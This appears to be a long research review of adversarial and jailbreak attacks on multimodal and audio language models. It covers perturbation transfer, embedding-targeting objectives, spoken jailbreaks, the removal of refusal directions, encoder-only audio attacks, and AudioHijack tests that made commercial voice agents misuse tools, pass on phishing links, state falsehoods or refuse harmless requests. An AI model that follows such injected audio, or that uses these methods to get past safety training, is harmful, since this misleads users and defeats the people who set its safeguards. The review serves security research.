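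Image and sound vectors enter the same language model, but sharing that model is unlikely to make an image perturbation work when its numbers are copied into audio. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test using only pictures, on versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders but the same language model. Although the perturbations only had to make captions or answers wrong, they transferred poorly between different groups of encoders, and the shared language model did not help much. An audio encoder presumably differs more from a vision encoder than two vision encoders differ from each other.

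### Attacks on pictures of sound

A spectrogram suits image attacks better than a waveform does, because it is already a grid and a network designed for pictures can process it. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) used spectrograms to run two image attacks on music in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They trained one network on spectrograms and another directly on waveforms, both to recognise ten genres in a collection of 1,000 clips. The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, like the aligned perturbation above. The second, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps.

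Koerich and colleagues computed the perturbations using the spectrogram network, converted the perturbed spectrograms back into sound, and fed the sound to the waveform network, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. The waveform network recognised the genre of 78.29% of clips converted from unperturbed spectrograms. Accuracy fell to 27.91% with the single-step attack and 33.35% with the iterative one, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

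This is the closest published experiment to playing an image perturbation as sound, but it didn't use a photograph. The attack algorithm came from image research, but it computed the perturbation using the gradient of a network trained on sound. Both networks in the experiment had learned the same task from the same collection.

Koerich and colleagues did not compare their perturbations with random noise of the same strength, which might also have caused some of the drop in accuracy. The perturbations had signal-to-noise ratios of about 15 decibels for the single-step attack and 20 for the iterative one, or roughly 19% and 10% of the music's amplitude. Four listeners noticed a difference in every pair of clips, mostly slight background noise.

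*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) compared white noise with the single-step attack on five networks that recognise everyday sounds and musical instruments. Across the networks, white noise at 20 decibels changed the label of 21% of recordings, while the attack at the same strength changed 31%. The sounds and networks differ from those of Koerich and colleagues, so one can't simply subtract these figures from theirs.

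Subramanian and colleagues also tried far quieter perturbations, at about 49 to 56 decibels. They computed these against four networks that take spectrograms and tested them on one that takes waveforms. At most 0.2% succeeded. Their algorithms stop once they have fooled the network under attack, which leaves little margin for fooling a different one, so a stronger attack at the same loudness might do better. The perturbations that did transfer from spectrogram to waveform networks in large numbers were loud enough to hear.

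Converting a spectrogram into sound is a separate difficulty, although Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) describe it as straightforward in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*. The conversion is accurate when the attacker has kept the phase of the original recording, meaning the position of each frequency's wave in its cycle, which a spectrogram leaves out. Koerich and colleagues kept the phase for their main experiment.

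The researchers had to estimate the phase to turn mel spectrograms, the kind omni-models use, back into sound. Even without a perturbation, the reconstructed music had a signal-to-noise ratio of only 8.71 decibels, which they considered too noisy to be worth testing on the waveform network. An attacker who added an image's perturbation to a mel spectrogram would face the same loss of quality when converting it to sound, before it reached the model.

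### Why video is easier

Perturbations have crossed from image models to video models with much more success. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, perturbed videos one frame at a time using only networks trained on still pictures. For each frame x, they searched for the change that turned the features F in a middle layer of the image network as far as possible from their original direction:

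minimise cos(F(x + d), F(x)), with no pixel value changing by more than 16/255

They then joined the frames into a video and tested it on six action-recognition networks not used in the search. When they combined four image networks, the attack succeeded in an average of 77.88% of cases on one video dataset and 65.68% on the other.

A frame of a video is a picture, so the perturbation reaches the video network without conversion, as pixels in their original places. Image and video networks also process those pixels in similar ways. Wei and colleagues found that the middle-layer features of the two kinds of network resembled each other, and that as the search turned an image network's features away from their original direction, a video network's features turned almost in step. All six video networks were built on the ResNet architecture, and a ResNet for still pictures was the best single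 source of perturbations, averaging 75% on the first collection, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three image networks. In terms of the calculation above, the gradients were clearly correlated.

Wei and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success. Making an assistant produce a particular sentence is a much narrower goal, and they did not attempt anything comparable. Their result shows that perturbations can transfer between kinds of input when the encoders respond to the same features. It would be a poor guide to transfer between photographs and speech, whose encoders start from different data.

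No published experiment appears to have optimised a perturbation on a photograph, converted it to sound and given it to an omni-model. There are fairly strong reasons to expect failure if the numbers are simply copied into a waveform, and weaker ones if the conversion preserves some structure that both encoders might respond to. These reasons come from a simplified calculation and related cases, and neither they nor the lack of a test proves that the attack is impossible. A useful test would compare the converted perturbation with random noise of the same loudness and with the same numbers in shuffled order, because any sufficiently loud sound can disturb a model's reply.

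### Leading a picture and a sound to the same point

An attacker can make a new perturbation for sound that aims at the same target representation as the image perturbation, without reusing its values. This requires a space in which pictures and sounds with similar meanings lie close together. *ImageBind* (2023) presents such a space for six kinds of input. According to *From Latent to Engine Manifolds* (2024), each kind of input has its own encoder, sound enters as a spectrogram, and every encoder outputs a vector of the same length. Training matches pictures with each of the other kinds, for example with captions or the soundtracks of videos. Related sounds and texts end up near each other without appearing together in training, because both lie close to the matching pictures. PandaGPT, the chatbot in the early experiment on images and sounds, uses ImageBind's encoders.

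Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a similar model for text, images and sound. The attacker chooses a target y, such as a phrase, and looks for a perturbation that turns the vector v of a picture or recording x towards the vector of the target:

minimise 1 − cos(v(x + d), v(y)), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The recording should still sound much the same to a person, but any program that works from the vector should treat it as the phrase. The attacker doesn't need to know which program will be used.

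Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned a wrong label or caption to each of 100 sound recordings and counted how often the model picked it.

| Perturbation budget | ImageBind, label | ImageBind, caption | AudioCLIP, label | AudioCLIP, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13% | 1% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 48% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The two models can't be compared using these budgets, because the budgets limit changes to the spectrogram for ImageBind and to the waveform for AudioCLIP. With ImageBind, an attacker would still have to turn the altered spectrogram into a recording. Altered images reached their targets in 100% of cases on both models when no pixel value changed by more than 16/255.

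The perturbed inputs matched their false descriptions more closely than unperturbed inputs match their true ones. On ImageBind, recordings and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.11, whereas perturbed recordings and their false labels reached 0.78 at a perturbation budget of 0.05. For pictures, the figures were 0.29 and 0.96. A search can evidently find parts of the embedding space that ordinary pictures and sounds don't occupy.

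A common target works in this setting, but it does not spare the attacker a new search for each input. For a small perturbation, the vector of a recording s changes roughly as

v(s + d) ≈ v(s) + J × d

where J is a table with one column for every audio sample, listing how fast each entry of the vector changes with that sample. To reach a target t, the attacker needs a d for which J × d comes close to t − v(s). The starting point v(s) belongs to this one recording, and J depends on both the recording and the audio encoder. A perturbation computed for a photograph solves an equation with a different starting point and a different J, so it is no more a solution here than random numbers would be. Even two photographs generally need different perturbations to reach the same target.

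The target is also specific to one model's embedding space. Perturbed pictures that reached their targets in ImageBind had a 0% success rate on AudioCLIP, as did pictures perturbed for AudioCLIP when tested on ImageBind. Zhang and colleagues overcame this for pictures by computing perturbations against two related encoders at once.

### The gap between kinds of input

The modality gap, the separation between a model's vectors for different kinds of input, complicates the idea of a common target. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures and captions. CLIP gives every input a vector of length one. The vectors for pictures and captions occupied entirely separate regions, and their averages were 0.82 apart, where opposite vectors would be 2 apart.

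Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the encoders before training. An untrained encoder sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the position of the cone depends on the random starting weights. Two encoders therefore begin with separate cones, even when they have the same architecture and process the same data. Training then does little to bring the cones together. Its contrastive loss for a picture xᵢ with caption yᵢ is

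−log [exp(xᵢ · yᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ ÷ τ)]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss becomes small once the right caption is clearly closer than the wrong ones, even if it is still far away.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, add a proof that, under certain conditions, early training removes variation along the direction of the gap. Later training then aligns the two kinds of input in every other direction and leaves the gap in place. The explanation is still debated, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a mechanistic understanding as lacking. Liang and colleagues demonstrated the gap for images, text, video, medical images and protein sequences, so its size for sound needs to be measured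 separately.

How much the gap hinders an attacker depends on what the model does with the vector. Suppose it picks the nearest label, and a gap vector g at right angles to all other differences separates labels from recordings. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a recording x to any label is then

‖x − (y + g)‖² = ‖x − y‖² + ‖g‖²

where y is the position the label would have without the gap. The extra term is the same for every label and cannot change which one is nearest. An attacker can therefore fool a classifier without crossing the gap.

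Programs that generate text or pictures from the vector depend more on its position than classifiers do. Zhang and colleagues attacked pictures using only queries to ImageBind. An average cosine similarity of 0.26 with the target changed the label in 98% of cases, but pictures generated from the same vectors hardly ever showed the target. After a longer search raised the similarity to 0.37, 38% of the generated pictures showed the target.

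*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossFire, an attack that avoids the gap between modalities by first converting the target to the same modality as the input. To attack a picture, it uses an image generator to turn the phrase "A huge tiger" into a picture of a tiger, then alters the original picture to bring its vector close to that of the generated one. To attack a recording, it uses an audio generator to turn a similar phrase into a sound. On ImageBind, the cosine similarity between a photograph of a tiger and the generated picture was 0.67, compared with 0.29 between the photograph and the phrase.

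On a collection of captioned recordings, the conversion helped most at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Aiming directly at the phrase made a picture generator produce a tiger in 19% of cases, and CrossFire raised this to 87%. The share of PandaGPT's replies that mentioned a tiger rose from 14% to 76%. At a budget of 0.05, direct aiming already succeeded for 76% of pictures and 51% of text replies, and CrossFire raised these to 94% and 86%. The conversion seems to account for most of the gain, because CrossFire still produced tigers in 83% of cases at the smaller budget without its other refinement, a rescaling of the vectors.

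The AudioCLIP results are weaker support than they appear. For generated pictures, CrossFire's success rates on AudioCLIP match its rates on ImageBind to the percentage point at every budget. This is surprising because the two encoders responded so differently in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

CrossFire's success counts against a strict version of the common-target claim. It moves images toward the vector of a picture and recordings toward the vector of a sound, so the two attacks can share a meaning but have different target vectors. The attack works better when the target vector lies in the region occupied by the type of input being attacked.

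The gap is not a defence either. Chowers and colleagues found that, in models for pictures and text, a larger gap makes the output more likely to change when the vectors are slightly disturbed. Moving the vectors for one kind of input towards the average of the other made many models more robust without reducing accuracy. They studied disturbances such as random noise, rounding and reworded captions, so their result may not apply to computed perturbations of sound.

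A more serious limit on steering a speech assistant is how little a single vector can convey. When Dou and colleagues changed the target for pictures from a tiger to a dog playing with a ball, 56% of the generated pictures showed both the dog and the ball, at a budget where 98% had shown the tiger. Only 14% of the generated texts mentioned both, compared with 87% for the tiger. They did not repeat this test on sound. An instruction to send a particular message to a particular address has many more elements, and every one has to be right.

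Omni-models leave an attacker more room because they turn a recording into a sequence of vectors rather than a single one. *Con Instruction* came close to testing a common target in this setting. It moved both pictures and sounds towards the token vectors of written requests, but used separate models and a separate search for each. How close together an omni-model places text, images and sound depends on its training. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues link close alignment between text and speech to jailbreaks that carry over from one to the other.

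## Does training a model to treat text, images and sound alike make attacks carry over?

The developers of an omni-model want it to answer a question the same way whether the user types it or says it aloud. If they succeed, the model may also respond to a jailbreak the same way in both forms. *The Alignment Curse*, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AudioHijack), states this idea as a theorem and tests it on text and speech. Alignment here means that the model's internal vectors for a spoken sentence lie close to those for the same sentence in writing, not that the model behaves safely. The jailbreaks they convert from text to speech use ordinary words and no computed perturbation, so the weakness that carries over is to certain kinds of wording.

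### A limit on how far speech and text can differ

Suppose someone reads a set of written prompts aloud. Inside the model, the written prompts produce vectors with one distribution, P_text, and the recordings produce vectors with another, P_audio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how distinguishable the two are:

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average of ln[P_audio(z) ÷ P_text(z)], over vectors z from the recordings

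The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. At 0.02, a typical vector from a recording is only about 1.02 times as likely under P_audio as under P_text, so guessing whether it came from audio or text is little better than chance. At 3.33, a typical vector is about 28 times as likely under P_audio.

The theorem concerns any kind of reply, such as a harmful one. If the divergence is at most d, then

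|chance after speech − chance after text| ≤ √(d ÷ 2)

The proof starts from f(z), the chance that the model gives this kind of reply given the vector z. The rest of the model is the same for both kinds of input, so f is the same too, and only the distribution of z differs. Because f lies between 0 and 1, its averages over the two distributions can differ by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of vectors. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(d ÷ 2).

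The limit reaches 1 at a divergence of 2, which Chen and colleagues call the curse line. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee at or above this value. The divergence must be much smaller for the guarantee to be useful, since even a divergence of 0.5 allows a difference of 50 percentage points.

A cascaded assistant with a perfect transcript has zero divergence between text and speech, so any attack wording that works in writing also works when spoken. This problem existed before omni-models, which approach the same zero divergence as their text and speech vectors move closer together.

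### The estimates for one model

Chen and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and ran three text jailbreak methods on them, known as PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM. A speech synthesiser read the resulting prompts aloud. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were:

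| Method | Estimated divergence | Largest difference allowed | Score in text | Score in speech | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The drops for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo stay within their limits, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The scores are graded judgements, not probabilities, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the replies were harmful. This problem is fairly minor, because the proof would also cover the average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the reply.

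The divergence estimates are more doubtful. Chen and colleagues reduced each vector to 15 numbers, trained a classifier to tell speech vectors from text vectors, and calculated the divergence from its predictions. Discarding information can lower a divergence but never raise it, so the full vectors may differ more than estimated. The theorem also assumes a z that determines the probability of every possible reply. A language model writing a long answer draws on vectors from every position in its input, across many layers, and 15 numbers can't capture all of that information.

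AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount in speech, although their estimated divergences differ by a factor of 15. The divergence is therefore a poor predictor of the actual drop, which is consistent with the theorem because it only sets an upper limit on the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that ReNeLLM did worse in speech because the synthesiser distorted its prompts.

### Four models and an exception

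The same comparison on all five models gave the following scores, with text first and speech second:

| Model | PAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.80 → 0.69 |
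| InteractiveOmni | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.21 |

PAP's score changed by less than 0.1 on every model except InteractiveOmni. The spoken PAP prompts averaged 0.70 across all five models, while the best of four methods designed for audio averaged 0.62. None of those four used gradients, so these results don't show how spoken PAP prompts compare with a gradient-based attack like AudioHijack.

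InteractiveOmni lost between 0.47 and 0.61, and its estimated divergences were 3.13 to 3.40. Chen and colleagues conclude that its text and speech vectors may be too far apart for jailbreaks to transfer well. This is plausible, but no prediction follows from the theorem at such divergences, and the largest drop occurred at the smallest of the three. Two audio methods that combine speech with written text still scored 0.63 and 0.69 on the model, so the separation didn't protect it in general. Chen and colleagues report divergences for only two models, which differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from their results that closer alignment causes more transfer.

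### Refusals may carry over too

The theorem limits the difference in both directions, so it also applies to good behaviour. If a model gives harmful replies to 2% of written requests and the divergence is 0.02, it can give harmful replies to at most 12% of the spoken versions. In the tests, harmful requests with no jailbreak scored an average of 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. The share of replies without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech, so the models explicitly refused less often, though their answers were hardly more harmful.

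*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides direct evidence of a shared mechanism. Foo and Lee averaged a model's internal vectors for harmful spoken requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. They removed this direction from the vectors while the model processed new requests, and measured how strongly its first word leaned towards refusing. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing it at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered this measure from 6.85 to −0.25, a slight lean towards complying. Removing the corresponding direction where sound enters the language model changed the measure by only 0.013.

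Foo and Lee also computed a refusal direction from written requests alone. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The model's refusal of spoken requests therefore seems to depend largely on what its language model learned from text.

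Several details weaken this conclusion. All the speech was synthetic, and most of it repeated the text verbatim. The harmless requests came from templates, and when Foo and Lee used more natural ones to find the direction, the effect of removing it shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A change in the first word also did not always change the answer. Removing the direction shifted the first-word measure by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and another model, DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

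Refusals often fail to carry over from text to images and sound. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three omni-models on harmful requests. The models complied with 82% to 86% of requests that used images and 21% to 58% of those in speech. The refusal directions for text, images and sound were similar, but non-text inputs also shifted the models' internal vectors in a different direction, and images alone shifted them furthest. Larger shifts made it harder to separate refused requests from answered ones. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the shift, the models generally complied less often.

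That intervention suggests that bringing other inputs closer to text can make a model safer. Aligning them with text carries over how the model handles text, including its refusal of blunt harmful requests and its vulnerability to cleverly worded ones. Whether alignment makes the model less safe therefore depends on which kind of request an attacker uses.

### Requests moved to speech and pictures

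In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and open models with harmful requests converted to speech or partly placed in pictures. Requests in plain synthetic speech rarely succeeded in most categories. The exception was requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which succeeded 19% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% on GPT-4o's audio model.

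Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, contrast such figures with a 0% success rate for text. But the text result for GPT-4o comes from a version released in August 2024, and the speech result comes from a separate audio model released that October. Differences between the two models could explain some of the gap.

A comparison within the audio model is more informative. Adding an echo to the speech, which left the words intelligible, raised the success rate in the same category from 25% to 74%. The theorem implies that if two success rates differ by D, the divergence must be at least 2 × D². With D = 0.49, the divergence between plain and echoed speech is at least 0.48, subject to sampling error and mistakes by the automatic judge. Identical wording evidently does not guarantee that two recordings are closely aligned inside a model.

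The spread was even wider for images. In the same category, the most effective method reached 89% on one of Meta's Llama 4 models, while the highest figures for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o were between 17% and 24%.

### From pictures of words to perturbed images

The proof would apply to pictures as well as speech, provided one compares them with text of the same meaning. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same 520 harmful requests as text, as synthetic speech, and as pictures and videos of the written words. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% in each form. The refusal direction for text had a cosine similarity of 0.941 with the one for pictures and 0.974 with the one for speech. Foo and Lee measured only 0.76 between speech and text on the same model with other prompts, so these similarities depend considerably on how researchers compute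 them.

Refusals fell to about 75% when Wang and colleagues split a request between two kinds of input, such as text and a picture. The refusal directions for these mixed inputs were 45% to 72% as long as the one for text, so harmful and harmless requests lay closer together.

These pictures were black text on a white background, which the model could read. Wang and colleagues also tried generated pictures of real-world scenes. The similarity between the model's vectors for these pictures and for the written requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 in the later layers. For pictures of words, it stayed above 0.85 in most layers. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that refusal directions from text help models refuse harmful images. However, the vectors for all images, including harmless ones, shared a component that could point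 towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, strengthening the refusal direction made the model reject 96.4% of harmless images. D'Incà and colleagues separated harmful from harmless images much better after subtracting the average vector for plain coloured images.

A perturbed photograph fits none of these pairings. If it shows a street, a person still sees a street, and a spoken description of the street would leave out the attack. Some image attacks do have a verbal equivalent. Bailey and colleagues' Prompt Matching, for instance, made a picture act on the model like a particular written instruction, which an attacker could read aloud. But people nearby could hear that command, and it would not use the image perturbation.

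Even where a verbal equivalent exists, going from image to sound by way of text weakens the guarantee. If the divergence from text is d₁ for the images and d₂ for the recordings, the chance of a given reply can differ between image and recording by as much as

√(d₁ ÷ 2) + √(d₂ ÷ 2)

Two divergences of 0.5 bring this to 1, where it rules nothing out.

To apply the theorem directly, researchers would first need a rule for pairing each perturbed image with a recording, fixed before they saw whether the recording worked. They would then have to estimate the divergence between the two sets of vectors inside a single omni-model, using the attack inputs themselves, because the vectors of perturbed inputs can lie well away from those of ordinary photographs and speech. The estimate would have to cover everything in the model that influences the reply and come out well below 2. To test the prediction,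 they would also need success rates for both sets, counted the same way, with unperturbed images and recordings as controls.

Foo and Lee's experiment suggests a way to test whether image and sound attacks share a mechanism. Researchers could find the direction in which perturbed images shift the model's vectors, then remove that direction while the model processes a perturbed recording. If this stopped the sound attack and removing a random direction had no effect, the two attacks would probably exploit the same weakness.

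## Does a sound made against one model work on another?

The assistants in most homes and cars run on models with private weights, so an attacker is likely to compute the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the assistant's model. Most of what researchers know about this kind of transfer comes from images.

### Image jailbreaks that worked on one model only

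Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised each image to make harmful replies to a set of harmful requests more probable, summing the loss over all the models under attack. Most of the models came from the Prismatic suite, whose members differ in known ways in their vision encoders, language models and training data.

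Each picture that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised against a single model jailbroke that model within about 500 steps, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then optimised each picture against eight models at once, a common way to find perturbations that generalise. These pictures jailbroke all eight models but none outside the group, and optimising them took about as many steps as it did for one model.

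Attacks transferred only between near-copies. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made against the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. An image made against eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score near its maximum. One target resisted even this; it had the same starting weights as its relatives, but its adapter had gone through a separate round of training before the language model was trained with it. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how the adapter passes image vectors to the language model.

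They also suspect that a picture gives the search too much freedom. A text attack that picks 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 options, whereas a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. The search can easily find a picture that works on eight models but on no others. Sound has the same problem. A 15-second recording with 16-bit samples can be altered in about 10^435,000 ways, even if no sample may change by more than 0.001.

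In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues use their proof about networks with rotated internal vectors to explain why text jailbreaks often transfer when image jailbreaks don't. A change to the raw input affects two such networks equally, unlike a change to their internal vectors. They argue that text is the raw input of a vision-language model, while a picture acts more like a direct change to its internal vectors. In their tests, text optimised on two Prismatic models jailbroke some of 14 other models every time and others never. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the vectors leaving the two models' adapters were closely aligned.

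Sound also enters most audio-language models through an adapter, so the explanation predicts the same difficulty there. But this prediction is partly an analogy. A picture is raw input to the vision encoder, and two models with the same encoder process it identically up to their adapters.

### Image attacks designed to transfer

Later work reports better results. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute poor transfer to overfitting, in which the search exploits quirks of the surrogate. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly rotates, resizes and moves the picture during the search and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards replies that are close in meaning to the target, even if the words differ. They report strong transfer from a single surrogate and more success than earlier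 gradient-based attacks in tests that included small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

*JailBound* (2025) reports success rates of 75% on GPT-4o, 70% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20% to 45% above rival methods. Those methods must therefore have succeeded at least 30% of the time on GPT-4o. That is hard to reconcile with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found, though differences in the requests or the grading may explain part of the discrepancy.

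These results show that the failures of 2024 were not a fixed limit, but they are less useful for a hidden attack on a speech assistant. UltraBreak's constraints encourage recognisable shapes and letters, which a user jailbreaking a model has no reason to hide. Matching the target's meaning is enough to produce a harmful answer, but a web address or tool command must match character for character.

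### Sounds tried on a second model

In a direct test on sound, *SoundBreak* trained a single soundtrack perturbation on many videos and measured the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on VideoLLaMA2 | Tested on Qwen2.5-Omni | Tested on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 4.61% | 3.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97% | 5.10% | 1.12% |
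| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80% | 3.80% | 4.40% |

The researchers read the fall from 10.27% on VideoLLaMA2 to 4.61% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.62% on Qwen3-Omni as poor transfer, but much of it reflects how little this attack affects the Qwen models. Perturbations computed on the Qwen models themselves reached only 5.10% and 4.40% respectively, so the one from VideoLLaMA2 did nearly as well. The VideoLLaMA2 perturbation was also very loud, with roughly 14 times the power of the original sound, and plain noise of that strength might spoil a few per cent of answers by itself.

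The table covers only the paper's weakest attack, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. A stronger attack doesn't use the correct answer and instead turns the audio encoder's vectors away from their original direction. It succeeded in 89% of cases on VideoLLaMA2, and a combination of all the attacks reached 96%. The researchers measured the encoder attack's transfer by the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and the perturbed sound, where lower values mean more disruption. The similarity fell to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's own encoder but stayed between 0.70 and 0.96 on the two Qwen encoders. The exact Qwen values depend on whether the results are read by row or by column, and the paper's text reads them both ways. These figures suggest weaker transfer, but they can't be converted into success rates.

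The 89% success rate also depended on the recordings. When the researchers tried the same perturbation on the same model with videos of musical performances, it succeeded in only 13% of cases. An attack whose success rate drops this much from one collection of videos to another is unlikely to work well on a different model.

*GRM* (2026) presents a jailbreak that perturbs selected frequency bands of speech, and tests perturbations made for each of four audio-language models on the other three. Most worked best on the model they were made for. Those made for Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception, with success rates of 71% on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70% on MERaLiON. Transfer tended to improve when the perturbation was stronger and covered more frequencies, but it also came with more damage to the speech, with word error rates of 43% and 29%.

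*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found modest transfer between two related speech recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Perturbations made against one model led to average word error rates on the other of 11.3% in one direction and 8.4% in the other. These errors fall far short of making a recogniser transcribe a command chosen by the attacker.

Spoken jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer much better, because any model that understands speech can understand their wording. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods in *The Alignment Curse* and found average scores of 0.58 and 0.71.

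### A perturbation aimed only at the encoder

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, describe an attack that needs no access to the language model. The attacker has a speech synthesiser say a command and records the vectors H₁ to H_L that the encoder produces for it, one for each time step. The search then looks for a single perturbation d that moves any recording x towards the whole sequence:

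minimise the average over x of (1/L) × Σₜ [1 − cos(Eₜ(x + d), Hₜ)], with no sample changing by more than 0.02

Here Eₜ is the encoder's output at step t. The target is also a sound, so the attack doesn't have to cross the modality gap between audio and text.

The attack was tested on Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder of OpenAI's openly released Whisper. Across three sets of 1,000 unseen recordings, the average success rate was 73% for a wake phrase, 93% for a command to unlock a door and 92% for a threat to delete data. Random noise under the same limit never succeeded. Leaving the language model out of the search halved the memory needed and made the search 3.7 times as fast.

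An attack counted as successful if the model's transcription matched the target. It did not have to make an assistant carry out the command. People may also notice the sound. Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation subtle and illustrate this with a spectrogram, but they allow it to reach 20 times the level that listeners in *I am bad* could not hear.

An attack on one model could work on others because developers reuse open encoders in closed products. Suppose two assistants have identical encoders, and a perturbed song produces exactly the same vectors as a spoken command. Each assistant then responds as if someone had spoken the command, because everything after the encoder receives the same input. The attacker does not need to know either language model or its safety training, and changing the language model would not remove the weakness. A cascaded assistant that transcribes speech with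 the same encoder would also be vulnerable.

Ziv and colleagues argue for transfer to a second product but tested only one model. In practice the match is approximate, and the remaining error may affect two language models differently. Developers also often train an encoder further after adopting it, so the same sound then produces different vectors. The Qwen team does this when it trains all parts of a model together. Even a perfect match gives the attacker no more than a spoken command would, so an assistant that asks for confirmation before it unlocks a door should still ask.

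Sharing a vision encoder did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures transfer, which seems to count against the argument. However, they optimised the pictures using the replies of complete models, so the search could find image vectors that had the desired effect only through those models' adapters. The encoder-only attack aims for vectors that real speech produces. Every product built on that encoder has to handle those vectors, so there is good reason to expect the attack to transfer better, provided the encoders are the same.

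### Agents from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they took the sounds from 50 successful trials on a local open model and sent them to the agents as files.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
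| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average of the six | 75% | 72% | 45% |

The first two agents run commercial versions of the open models on which Chen and colleagues computed the sounds. The success rates of 53% to 98% and 52% to 97% are therefore little evidence about transfer between different models. They mainly show that a perturbation can still work when a provider changes how a model is set up, such as by using a format for describing tools that the attacker doesn't know. They also support AudioHijack's assumption that a published model gives an attacker something close to white-box access to a product built on it.

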